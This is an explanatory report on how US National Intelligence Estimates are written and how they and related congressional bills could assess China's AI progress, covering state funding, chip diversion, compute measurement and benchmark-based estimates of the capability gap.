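# Intelligence estimates of foreign AI progress: what they can establish about state support, compute diversion and intentions

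## What a National Intelligence Estimate is and how it is written

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment on a foreign question. The Director of National Intelligence issues it on behalf of the intelligence community, the 18 US agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. An NIE usually addresses something nobody can look up, such as whether a government has decided to build a nuclear weapon, or how many missiles a rival will have in five years. It opens with the key judgments, which are its main conclusions, each with a probability, a confidence level or both. Most estimates stay secret. Congress has ordered one on Chinese biotechnology, and bills from 2025 and 2026 ask for similar assessments of Chinese AI. The agencies have not published an NIE on Chinese AI, though they may have written one.

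The Congressional Research Service's December 2011 overview, *Intelligence Estimates*, describes NIEs as the highest and most formal level of US strategic analysis. It also relays a warning from someone who had worked on them that estimates "are not predictions of the future" but considered judgments about the likely course of events, and sometimes about more than one possible course.

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside specialists in the Director's office, runs the work. Its members include the national intelligence officers, each of whom covers a region or a subject such as science and technology. There were about 18 of these officers in 2006, according to UPI (2006).

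### Who asks for one, and how it differs from other papers

Senior civilian and military officials make most requests for estimates, and congressional leaders make some, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The Council can also start an estimate itself with the Director's authorisation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. Congress usually asks informally, but it has occasionally put the request into law, as it did for Iran's nuclear programme in the defence act for fiscal 2007. The executive branch dislikes such legal requirements. When a section of a House bill for fiscal 2008 would have required an NIE on climate change, the Bush administration objected that the section "sets a harmful precedent", and the negotiators dropped the requirement.

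Readers often confuse an NIE with the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes every year because a 2020 statute requires it. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) looks mainly at the coming year and covers everything from drug traffickers to space weapons. AI shares its technology chapter with quantum computing. An NIE covers a single subject, can look much further ahead, and has room for the evidence and the disagreements about it.

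A different weakness of single-agency papers is that readers cannot tell whether another agency would have reached the opposite conclusion. The agencies produce thousands of assessments a year, and one agency can finish a paper quickly from its own sources because nobody outside has to agree. In the view of the Congressional Research Service, an NIE at least makes the agencies confront and describe their differences.

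An NIE is also not a net assessment, which directly compares American and foreign strength. In late 1990, intelligence assessments (not an NIE, but under the same limit) led senators to expect a war against Iraq lasting at least six months, with heavy casualties. The ground war ended in days. A former Senate staffer later complained that the intelligence committee never had "blue team" information, the facts about American forces, and so did not know that stealth aircraft would take part. The limit is awkward for AI because policymakers most want to know how far behind China is, which requires a comparison. Analysts can compare a Chinese model with American models that are on sale, but anything an American company is still holding back counts as blue team information.

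In a congressional investigation, a committee can subpoena documents, question company executives under oath and publish what it finds, and its majority party writes the conclusions. The Director has no such powers over American firms, and section 308 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would put that limit into law. An investigation is therefore better for finding out what an American chip distributor knew about its customers, while an estimate is better for judging what a foreign ministry has decided.

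### The AI terms

An estimate on AI would use a few technical terms, including compute, which is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days. An analyst might be able to count the chips from outside, but the share of full speed achieved is much harder to observe, and the compute figure changes in direct proportion to it.

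Because companies use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing power. If a chip has 40 percent of an H100's processing power, 50,000 of them count as 20,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter in training.

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or supply listed technology to certain countries or companies. The US government applies them to advanced AI chips. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a user or country not covered by a licence. Remote access is when a company uses chips in another country's data centre over a network, without importing them. An estimate that counted remote access as diversion would overstate smuggling.

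Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. Analysts therefore have an unusual advantage with a rival's open-weight models, because they can examine them directly instead of inferring their performance from photographs or intercepted conversations. They can do this only with models the rival has chosen to release. The capability gap is the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's in reaching the same level.

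### From request to approval

Once the Director has authorised an estimate, the responsible national intelligence officer writes the terms of reference, a short paper that sets the questions, drafters and schedule, and circulates it to the agencies for comment. Paul Pillar, who was the officer for the Near East when the Council produced an earlier estimate on Iraq, told UPI that on an uncontroversial subject this step is an informal check that everyone accepts the plan. On a contentious subject, the agency heads get involved and may argue over the wording at the National Intelligence Board, the committee on which they sit.

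A badly framed question can settle the answer in advance. If the drafters ask "How much has state support sped up Chinese AI?", they presume that it has, whereas "What best explains the pace of Chinese AI?" allows for the answer that subsidies did little. The terms of reference can also mislead by what they leave out. Intelligence agencies have traditionally treated detailed American plans as outside their remit, yet China's supply of chips in two years will depend partly on which export licences Washington grants. The drafters therefore have to assume some American policy, and a reader who misses the assumption will misread the forecast.

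The drafters next work out what they do not know and ask the collecting agencies to try to fill the gaps. They can draw on human sources, intercepted communications, satellite imagery and open material such as company filings and foreign media. But new collection is slow. Recruiting someone inside a laboratory could easily take longer than producing the whole estimate, so the team writes mostly from what the agencies already hold and is tempted to fill the remaining gaps with assumptions.

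The intelligence officer then picks a lead drafter, who may be an agency analyst or an outside expert, and often several analysts from different agencies share the writing. In 2004, senior intelligence officials reviewed the Iraq intelligence and sharply criticized this stage. The Congressional Research Service quotes their finding that NIEs "rarely represent new analysis" and that the drafters are usually the same people whose earlier papers the estimate compiles. If that is right, agreement between an NIE and earlier assessments is weak corroboration, because the same analysts may have written both.

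The Council criticises the draft before it goes to the agencies, whose representatives then meet to go through it line by line. This meeting gives an estimate its authority, but John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA who had been in charge of the process, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down judgments. For example, if one agency thinks a company trained its model on smuggled chips and another doubts it, they might agree to say that the company "may have had access to" such chips, which is too vague to be useful. Agencies also bring their own interests to the negotiation, most obviously when a judgment about a threat bears on the size of American forces.

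Coordination requires all the main agencies to take part, and there is some doubt whether they do. In a Reuters story of 3 November 2026, published by The Jerusalem Post as *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, two US officials said that the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully". Both statements could be true if CIA officers still comment on drafts that they no longer help to write. An estimate on AI would still be weaker for it, since comments at the end are a poor substitute for involving analysts who know the sources from the start.

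Agencies that cannot agree may record their dissent. The National Security Act provides for alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", and these appear in the text or in what insiders call footnotes. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons relied heavily on aluminium tubes that most agencies believed were parts for enriching uranium, but some disagreed. Such a dissent is often the most informative passage in the document, but it helps only if people read it, and politicians can quote whichever view supports their case.

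Outside review is the least regular part of the process. Outside experts take part occasionally, but the 2004 review found that estimates drew little on independent knowledge or informed outside opinion. The Congressional Research Service thinks NIEs are most valuable where they depend on secret collection or on trends that outsiders know little about. On broad public subjects, they may do no better than leading academics, whose colleagues criticize their work openly. Chinese AI includes both kinds of subject. Outsiders can test the released models as well as any agency, and perhaps better, but only secret collection will reveal the government's private instructions to a company.

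Finally, the agency heads and the Director consider the text. Once they approve it, its conclusions become the Director's official position, and the estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. The Director is a political appointee, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47, along party lines (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). Political pressure on analysts is a risk at every stage, but at this one the Director alone decides whether the estimate is issued.

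An estimate normally takes months to produce. The 2002 Iraq estimate took about four weeks, under intense pressure from a Senate committee that wanted it before a vote on war, and parts of it were badly wrong. Haste was not the only cause, since the estimate largely repeated what earlier papers had concluded. When Cold War estimators had more requests than their staff could handle, they issued short papers with minimal argument and factual backing. In AI, a capability gap of a few months may close or double while an estimate spends half a year in coordination. A printed cut-off date, such as 14 March in the 2026 threat assessment, helps a little by showing readers how old the evidence is.

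### The analytic standards

Since 2007 the agencies have worked under Intelligence Community Directive 203, now in force as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with later amendments. It sets five standards for every analytic product. Analysts must be objective, keep their judgments independent of political considerations, deliver them in time to be useful, draw on all available sources, and apply nine rules of tradecraft. The rules cover how analysts describe sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, weigh alternative explanations and use graphics, as well as relevance to the customer, clear argument, consistency with earlier judgments, and accuracy.

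Several of these standards would matter in an estimate on AI. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on, such as the 40 percent in the training calculation, and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. They must also assess plausible rival hypotheses. If a Chinese company that seems to own few chips releases a surprisingly strong model, it may have found a better training method, distilled an American model, rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. An estimate that tested only the smuggling theory would fail the standard. Where they can, analysts should name indicators, which are observations that would change their minds. They should also not avoid a hard judgment just to lower the risk of being wrong.

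The directive exempts purely law enforcement information, which matters here because much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from criminal cases. An indictment is an accusation written by a prosecutor who is trying to win the case. The standards apply only when analysts use such material in an intelligence product, and they must then describe the source's motives and possible bias.

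The directive defines seven probability bands and gives two sets of terms for them. Analysts should use only one set, but if they mix the two, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
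| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

No term covers anything below 1 percent or above 99. The bands also differ in width, with "roughly even chance" spanning ten points and "likely" spanning twenty-five. The wide bands are a problem when one judgment rests on several others. An estimate might claim that smuggled chips reached a certain laboratory, that the laboratory used them for training, and that the training made its model better. If each step is "likely" given the one before, the probability that all three are true is between 0.55³ and 0.80³, or about 17 to 51 percent. In the directive's terms, that runs from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance". A reader who sees "likely" three times will probably believe the whole story, even though it is at best about as likely as not.

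Analysts may rarely use the scale in practice. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who had written and edited thousands of assessments, estimated that a tiny percentage of them used it. He called it restrictive and cumbersome. In the same passage he defined "quite unlikely" as less than 30 percent, a range that covers two of the directive's bands and part of a third. This is one man's experience, and it includes quick emails and phone calls as well as formal papers. An NIE gets far more editing. Still, when "likely" appears in a document that does not print the scale, it would be unwise to assume that the author meant 55 to 80 percent.

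### Likely, but with low confidence

Analysts rate their analytic confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high, based on the evidence and reasoning behind it rather than the probability of the event. Directive 203 bars them from stating confidence and probability in the same sentence, because readers kept confusing the two. A key judgment might therefore read, "A Chinese laboratory likely trained its newest model on smuggled chips," followed by, "We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one source whose access we cannot confirm."

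A hypothetical example shows why both sentences are necessary. Suppose the analysts began at even odds, and that a report like this one is twice as likely to reach them if the story is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds to two to one, a probability of 67 percent, which is "likely". A month later they learn that the source had only repeated a newspaper article they had already taken into account. The report therefore adds no new evidence, and the probability returns to 50 percent.

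Now suppose investigators had instead traced 300 similar shipments, and 200 had ended up in laboratories of this kind. The probability for the next shipment is again 67 percent, but throwing out any one record hardly changes it, so confidence could be high. Analysts would use the word "likely" in both cases, but an official should respond to them differently. In the first case, it is usually sensible to pay for more collection before imposing a penalty that would be hard to undo. In the second, more collection would add little, and the official has to decide what to do about a risk of two in three.

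Likelihood and confidence are not fully separate. "Almost certainly, with low confidence" makes little sense, because nobody can justify 95 percent on evidence they distrust. Weak evidence ought to move a judgment towards the middle of the scale. The directive also leaves low, moderate and high confidence undefined, so the Council has explained them in a box in its own products. In the box published with its 2007 estimate on Iran, high confidence generally meant high-quality information or a question that allows a solid judgment. Moderate meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low meant fragmentary, questionable or poorly corroborated information. Other agencies have used other criteria. Most put the quality of sources first, but some also consider the number of assumptions or the chance of deception, so "moderate confidence" may not mean the same thing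 at two agencies.

### Section 603 and the attempt to put the standards into law

Directive 203 is an executive document that a Director can amend. Section 603 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would write the directive's standards into the National Security Act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the section "codifies IC Directive 203". That is broadly right, since much of the wording is the same, though the bill has "shall" in many places where the directive has "should". Under the bill, agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict them.

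The section would also require every product that draws on several types of intelligence to include a passage explaining its tradecraft, covering its sources, uncertainties, assumptions, the alternatives it considered and any change from earlier judgments. Only the President's Daily Brief and papers under 300 words would be exempt. Agency heads would have to measure how well their analysts meet the standards and use the results to inform Congress. For an NIE on AI, the tradecraft passage could be more useful to the committees than the key judgments, because it would show them where the argument is weak.

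The Senate Intelligence Committee's text also omits the ban on putting confidence and likelihood in one sentence, the instruction not to avoid difficult judgments, and the seven percentages. It requires analysts to use the terms "defined in Intelligence Community Directive 203", which seems to let a future Director change the percentages by amending the directive. It sets no penalty for a product that falls short of its requirements.

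The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026 and it went onto the Senate calendar. The House Intelligence Committee approved a separate bill in July, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). The two sides then turned to the annual defence bill, which often carries intelligence legislation. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 as Division F. For now, analysts remain under the directive alone. Section 603 will become law by this route only if the negotiators kept it in Division F, both chambers pass the bill and the President signs it.

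## What Congress has asked to be told, from biotechnology to AI

Section 6708 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025; Public Law 119-60) requires the Director of National Intelligence, working through the National Intelligence Council, to produce an NIE within one year on China's advances in biotechnology and in any other significant field of science or technology that the Director considers related. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, so the estimate is due by 18 December 2026. It will go to the congressional intelligence and appropriations committees.

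Congress did not list questions for the estimate to answer or ask for a public version. By contrast, section 6716 of the same act orders an estimate on the Western Hemisphere, due by the same deadline, and sets out what it must contain. That estimate must look ten years ahead and cover four topics, including how countries in the region view partnership with the United States, China and Russia. The Director must also post an unclassified summary of its key findings online.

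The short wording lets the drafters pick questions for which they have evidence. But a paper could satisfy the law by describing Chinese gene-sequencing machines and drug trials in detail, without mentioning subsidies, stolen research or military aims. The estimate might also cover AI, since biologists use AI models to predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones, but only if the Director decides that the fields are related. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees may have given further instructions in private. Their *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* refers to a classified annex on the scope and intent of the committees' actions, and its public text does not discuss section 6708.

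The sentence matches section 803 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), H.R. 5167, word for word, except that the House draft left out the appropriations committees.

The House draft also contained a more ambitious order, Section 801, which is missing from the China chapter of the final act. It would have required the Director to prepare regular net assessments comparing China's economic, technological and industrial power with that of the United States. Analysts would have used public information to assess the United States and every kind of intelligence to assess China. For AI, this method would probably have made the American lead look smaller than it is, because public information leaves out most of what American laboratories have built but not released, while secret collection might turn up unreleased Chinese models.

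The law does not require the Director to announce the biotechnology estimate, so the public may not learn whether it arrives on time. The legal deadline does not guarantee that it will. The intelligence act for fiscal 2025 required the Director and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate and House Intelligence Committees complained that the group did not exist and that the agencies had been unresponsive to repeated inquiries about it.

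### The China AI Threat Assessment Act

On the day the biotechnology mandate became law, Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require an estimate on AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), H.R. 6909, would give the Director 180 days to send Congress an NIE on AI systems that Chinese entities develop or deploy. The House referred the bill to its intelligence committee.

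The estimate would have to cover five things:

- whether, and how far, Chinese commercial AI systems are biased, for example by ethnicity, religion, political views or nationality;
- the systems' training data, architecture and intended uses;
- how China might use them for influence operations, surveillance or manipulation of information against the United States and its allies;
- the risks that their global spread poses to democratic norms, civil liberties and military decisions;
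- recommendations for monitoring, assessing and countering malign uses of Chinese AI.

An estimate could cover all of this and still leave out much of what American policymakers argue about. The sponsors did not ask the agencies how much the Chinese government spends on AI, how many chips smugglers bring in, or what the government wants the technology for. They came closest to the last question in the bill's findings, where they suggested that Chinese systems may carry biases reflecting the country's political or military objectives.

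The bill's wording would also affect the answers. The sponsors asked "whether and to what extent" bias exists, so analysts could reply that they found little. But the sponsors asked only for the risks of global spread, so analysts who thought that cheap Chinese models did poor countries more good than harm would have no obvious place to say so. The bill also defines AI very broadly, to include any software that performs tasks, such as perception or prediction, that require human-like cognition. Read literally, that includes spam filters and face-recognition cameras, so the drafters would have to narrow the subject themselves in the terms of reference.

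An NIE is also an odd way to answer the question about bias, since outsiders can test open-weight models themselves. The agencies are more likely to have something to add on intended uses, particularly where the customer is a Chinese security service, but H.R. 6909 would give them only six months to collect intelligence and write the estimate. They had longer for biotechnology. Section 6616 of the 2026 act gave the Director 90 days to write a strategy for filling gaps in intelligence about Chinese investment in the American biotechnology industry and acquisition of its intellectual property. If the agencies acted on that strategy promptly, they had about nine months to collect before the estimate was due.

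### Why estimates avoid recommendations

By custom, an estimate leaves the choice of policy to officials. The last item in H.R. 6909 breaks with this custom.

One reason for the custom is that giving advice creates a stake in the outcome. An agency that has recommended a ban on Chinese models will find it harder to report a year later that the ban is failing, or that the models were harmless. Advice may also lead an official who opposes the ban to dismiss the whole estimate as advocacy, including its useful facts. The requirement in Directive 203 that analysts stay independent of political considerations also supports the custom.

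Analysts also lack much of the information they would need to give good advice. Whether a ban is wise depends partly on how many American companies use Chinese models, what switching would cost them and whether the government could enforce it, and most of that information falls outside foreign intelligence.

The custom frustrates readers, who usually want to know what to do. Analysts can still help by judging the likely effects of each option. An estimate could properly include the judgment that developers of Chinese models would probably lose little revenue if Washington barred federal contractors from using them, because that is a judgment about foreign companies. It could not properly recommend that Washington impose the ban. Vindman and Pfluger asked how the agencies should monitor Chinese AI, which the agencies can properly answer because it concerns their own work. They also asked how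 the United States and its allies should counter it, which is a policy question.

### The China AI Power Report Act

In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner proposed the *China AI Power Report Act*, which would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to write a report on Chinese AI within 180 days of enactment, followed by three annual reports. The Secretaries would consult the Director of National Intelligence, among other officials, and use existing intelligence products where practicable. But the reports would not be NIEs, and the intelligence agencies would not have to agree on their conclusions.

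This has some advantages. The Secretaries could make policy recommendations, and the bill tells them to compare Chinese figures with American and allied ones where applicable, which an NIE would struggle to do. A yearly report also suits a fast-moving subject better than a single estimate. However, the Commerce Department administers the export controls on AI chips, and the bill would have its Secretary help assess how well those controls work and identify loopholes. A department has reasons to judge its own rules leniently, or to exaggerate a loophole when it wants more power.

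Some of the bill's sixteen items are extremely detailed. The Secretaries would have to report the transistor counts of Chinese chips, the defect rates of chip-making tools and the origin of the batteries in humanoid robots. The bill requires numbers for some of the questions that matter most to an estimate of Chinese progress, but only descriptions for others.

**Public funding.** The Secretaries would have to report the total of national, provincial and municipal investment in AI, and name each recipient and the amount it received. They would also have to cover subsidies for costs such as compute, infrastructure, water and energy. The bill does not expressly require a total for these subsidies, though it requires one for foreign investment, which is not state support.

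The total for government investment could easily mislead. If the national government gives a province 10 billion yuan for AI and the province passes it on to a city, which spends it, adding up the three levels of government gives 30 billion. Definitions are a problem too. A state fund that buys shares at the market price is investing in the company without doing it a favour. A low-interest loan from a state bank is a favour, but it fits neither category neatly. Even a perfect total would not show what the money achieved, because some companies would have built the same models without it.

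The U.S. Senate bill would also require the Secretaries to report China's total AI computing capacity, the number and types of chips at the five most capable Chinese entities, and the location and energy capacity of the main data centres. But the bill does not set a unit for the total. An Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so two analysts could count the same chips correctly and reach totals that differ by a factor of two. The bill asks for the numerical precision used for individual chips and training runs, but not for the national total.

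**Diversion** is probably the hardest item to answer. The Secretaries would describe how controlled American chips reached mainland China, and through which companies and countries. They would also estimate how many chips arrived, how much compute they provide and what percentage of China's total compute that is.

A percentage looks exact even when the figures behind it are poor. Suppose China has between 100,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted chips, and between 700,000 and 900,000 of all other AI chips. The diverted share would be between 10 and 30 percent. A report that gave only the midpoint, 20 percent, would not show that diverted chips could be a modest part of the country's supply or nearly a third of it. The bill does not require a range or a confidence level for this figure or any other.

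The word "mainland" also narrows this item. If smugglers divert chips to a data centre in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company, the item doesn't cover them, even though the company can use them.

**Remote access.** A separate item covers compute that Chinese companies use abroad and asks for the "degree" of remote access. The Secretaries could answer with a number or a word such as "extensive". The item includes both lawful cloud rental and evasion of export controls, so anyone using a combined figure to judge enforcement would first have to separate the two.

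Leaving rented compute out of the total also raises the diverted share. In the middle case of the example above, 200,000 of the million H100-equivalents in China were diverted. If Chinese companies rent another 600,000 abroad, the diverted chips make up 20 percent of the compute in China but only 12.5 percent of what the companies can use. Both figures are correct, so people on opposite sides of an argument about smuggling can cite different ones.

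**The Party's goals.** At the end of an item on Chinese regulation, the U.S. Senate bill calls for the goals for AI that the Chinese Communist Party has "explicitly and implicitly stated". The explicit goals are in published plans and speeches. Analysts have to infer implicit goals, often from behaviour, and it is unclear how much inference "implicitly stated" would allow the Secretaries. They could arguably comply by carefully summarising Party documents, without judging whether the leaders mean what they wrote.

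Other parts of the same item may provide better evidence. The Secretaries would have to analyse the Party's efforts to learn more about advanced AI, for example by making companies disclose information or hand over models. They would also have to analyse Chinese efforts to prevent people from losing control of autonomous AI systems. Both kinds of effort are more informative than a speech because they require the government or the companies to give something up.

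On distillation, the bill would require the Secretaries only to describe the "licit or illicit methods", such as unauthorised distillation, that Chinese entities use "to steal" foreign intellectual property related to AI. A licit method would not normally count as stealing, so the Secretaries would have to decide whether ordinary distillation belongs in the report.

They would not have to estimate how much more a company achieved with the stolen input than it would have without it. Congress could therefore receive a full list of tactics and still not know whether they advanced Chinese models by a week or a year. Requiring a number might not fix this, because officials may state a weak guess too precisely. It would be better for Congress to ask for a range and the main assumptions behind it, and to let officials answer that the evidence does not support an estimate.

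Husted and Warner's text closely follows an earlier House proposal. In June 2026 James Moylan, the delegate from Guam, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add a similar reporting requirement to the annual defence bill. The items on funding, total compute and distillation are nearly identical. But the Commerce Secretary would write Moylan's report without the Secretary of State, and would send it only to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, not to the intelligence committees, which are best placed to compare it with secret intelligence.

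### Assessments before AI exports

Section 709 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027, would involve the National Intelligence Council in individual export decisions. At least 90 days before the Commerce Secretary grants a licence to export AI technology, the Director would have to send the President and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks. The same would apply before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government, although the committee mentions only licences in its report on the section.

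Each assessment would cover ten subjects, including the recipient country's own export controls, its ties to China and Russia, any actual or suspected transfers of AI technology to either country, and the likely uses of the export. Analysts would also judge whether the agencies and American companies could detect leaks almost as they happen. None of the ten subjects expressly requires a number, so analysts could call the risk of diversion "significant" without indicating whether they expected 100 or 3,000 chips out of 10,000 to go missing.

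These assessments would be narrower than an NIE, which is partly a strength. A judgment about one shipment to one country is relatively easy to check, because inspectors can visit the data centre a year later and count the chips. After a few dozen cases, the committees would have some idea of how accurate the agencies' judgments were.

The difficulty is the number of cases, because the section has no minimum shipment size and no exemption for close allies. Its definition of AI technology covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, American model weights and all semiconductor manufacturing equipment. If Commerce wanted to license the sale of one server to a company in an allied country, the Council would apparently have to write an assessment and the buyer would have to wait three months. A small staff facing many such requests would probably resort to standard paragraphs.

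One of the ten subjects is whether the export would reinforce American dominance in AI. That depends heavily on American companies and their competitors, so analysts who address it move away from foreign intelligence and come close to recommending a sale. The Senate Intelligence Committee also wrote into the section that US policy is to export American chips, cloud services and models to partners who meet strict security standards. Analysts assessing a sale to such a partner would know which answer Congress wanted.

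### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

None of these AI requirements was law when the negotiated defence bill came out in December 2026. The House and Senate each released a version of that bill, so it was not yet final, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

Section 709, like section 603, would most likely be in the intelligence division if the negotiators kept it. The report on Chinese AI power could be in another division because it concerns Commerce and State. The Senate Armed Services Committee said the negotiated text came from its own bill of 16 June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Both bills predate Husted and Warner's proposal, but Moylan offered his amendment before the House vote. If the negotiators included a report on Chinese AI power, they may therefore have started from his wording, which has a shorter list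 of recipients.

| Question | Statute or bill | Kind of answer demanded |
|---|---|---|
| How far has Chinese biotechnology advanced? | Section 6708, Public Law 119-60 (in force) | An NIE, with the contents left to the Director |
| Are Chinese commercial AI systems biased? | H.R. 6909 | A judgment on whether they are and to what extent |
| What risks does their global spread pose? | H.R. 6909 | A description of risks |
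| How should the agencies and US allies respond? | H.R. 6909 | Recommendations |
| How much public money supports Chinese AI? | China AI Power Report Act, item 8 | A total for government investment and amounts by recipient; no express total for subsidies |
| How much AI compute does China have? | China AI Power Report Act, item 9 | A national total and chip counts for five entities |
| How much compute do Chinese entities use remotely? | China AI Power Report Act, item 14 | The "degree", in numbers or words |
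| How much of China's compute comes from diverted chips? | China AI Power Report Act, item 15 | Chip quantities, total capacity and a percentage, with a description of the routes |
| What are the Party's goals for AI? | China AI Power Report Act, item 12 | A description of explicit and implicit goals |
| How do Chinese entities use distillation and theft? | China AI Power Report Act, item 7 | A description of methods, with no estimate of the gain |
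| Do American export controls work? | China AI Power Report Act, item 16 | A judgment, a list of loopholes and recommendations |
| What are the risks of a particular AI export or agreement? | Section 709, S. 4615 | A written assessment of ten subjects, with no number expressly required |

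## Measuring how capable a rival's AI models are

Analysts have better evidence on how well China's released models perform than on anything else an AI estimate would have to judge. They can give an open-weight model thousands of tasks and count how many it solves, and sceptics can repeat the test without access to secrets. Cold War analysts could not test-fire Soviet missiles themselves, so they worked out the missiles' range and accuracy from satellite photographs and from telemetry, the radio signals that a missile transmits during a test flight.

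Most of the published tests concern three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which also calls itself Z.ai and makes the GLM models). The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in newer notices), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

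### From scores to months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and a week later CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It reached that figure in four steps.

CAISI first chose nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the list in advance, so it could not drop a test because of the result. It wrote one of the benchmarks, PortBench, itself and has never published the tasks.

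CAISI then ran the models under the same conditions. On the longer tasks, every model used the same agent software and had the same limit on how much text it could process. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

| Benchmark (percent of tasks solved) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
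|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

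A plain average of these scores would be hard to interpret, because the models have nearly run out of questions to get wrong in mathematics and have plenty left in hacking. CAISI therefore combined them with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

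A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which here covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

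Finally, CAISI converted points into months by finding the first American model that performed at about V4 Pro's level. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a little over eight months before late April 2026.

CAISI puts the margin of error on V4 Pro's score at 28 points either way. American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, or 57 a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the result far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

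Both comparisons can be accurate. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 at competition mathematics but lost badly to it at hacking, and a single ability score can't show both results. An official who cares about cyberattacks should ask for the hacking result and ignore the average.

### The current figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure for the lag between open-weight and closed models. It counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index.

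Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own general index of AI capability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October, found a longer gap in hacking, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scoring at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

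Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

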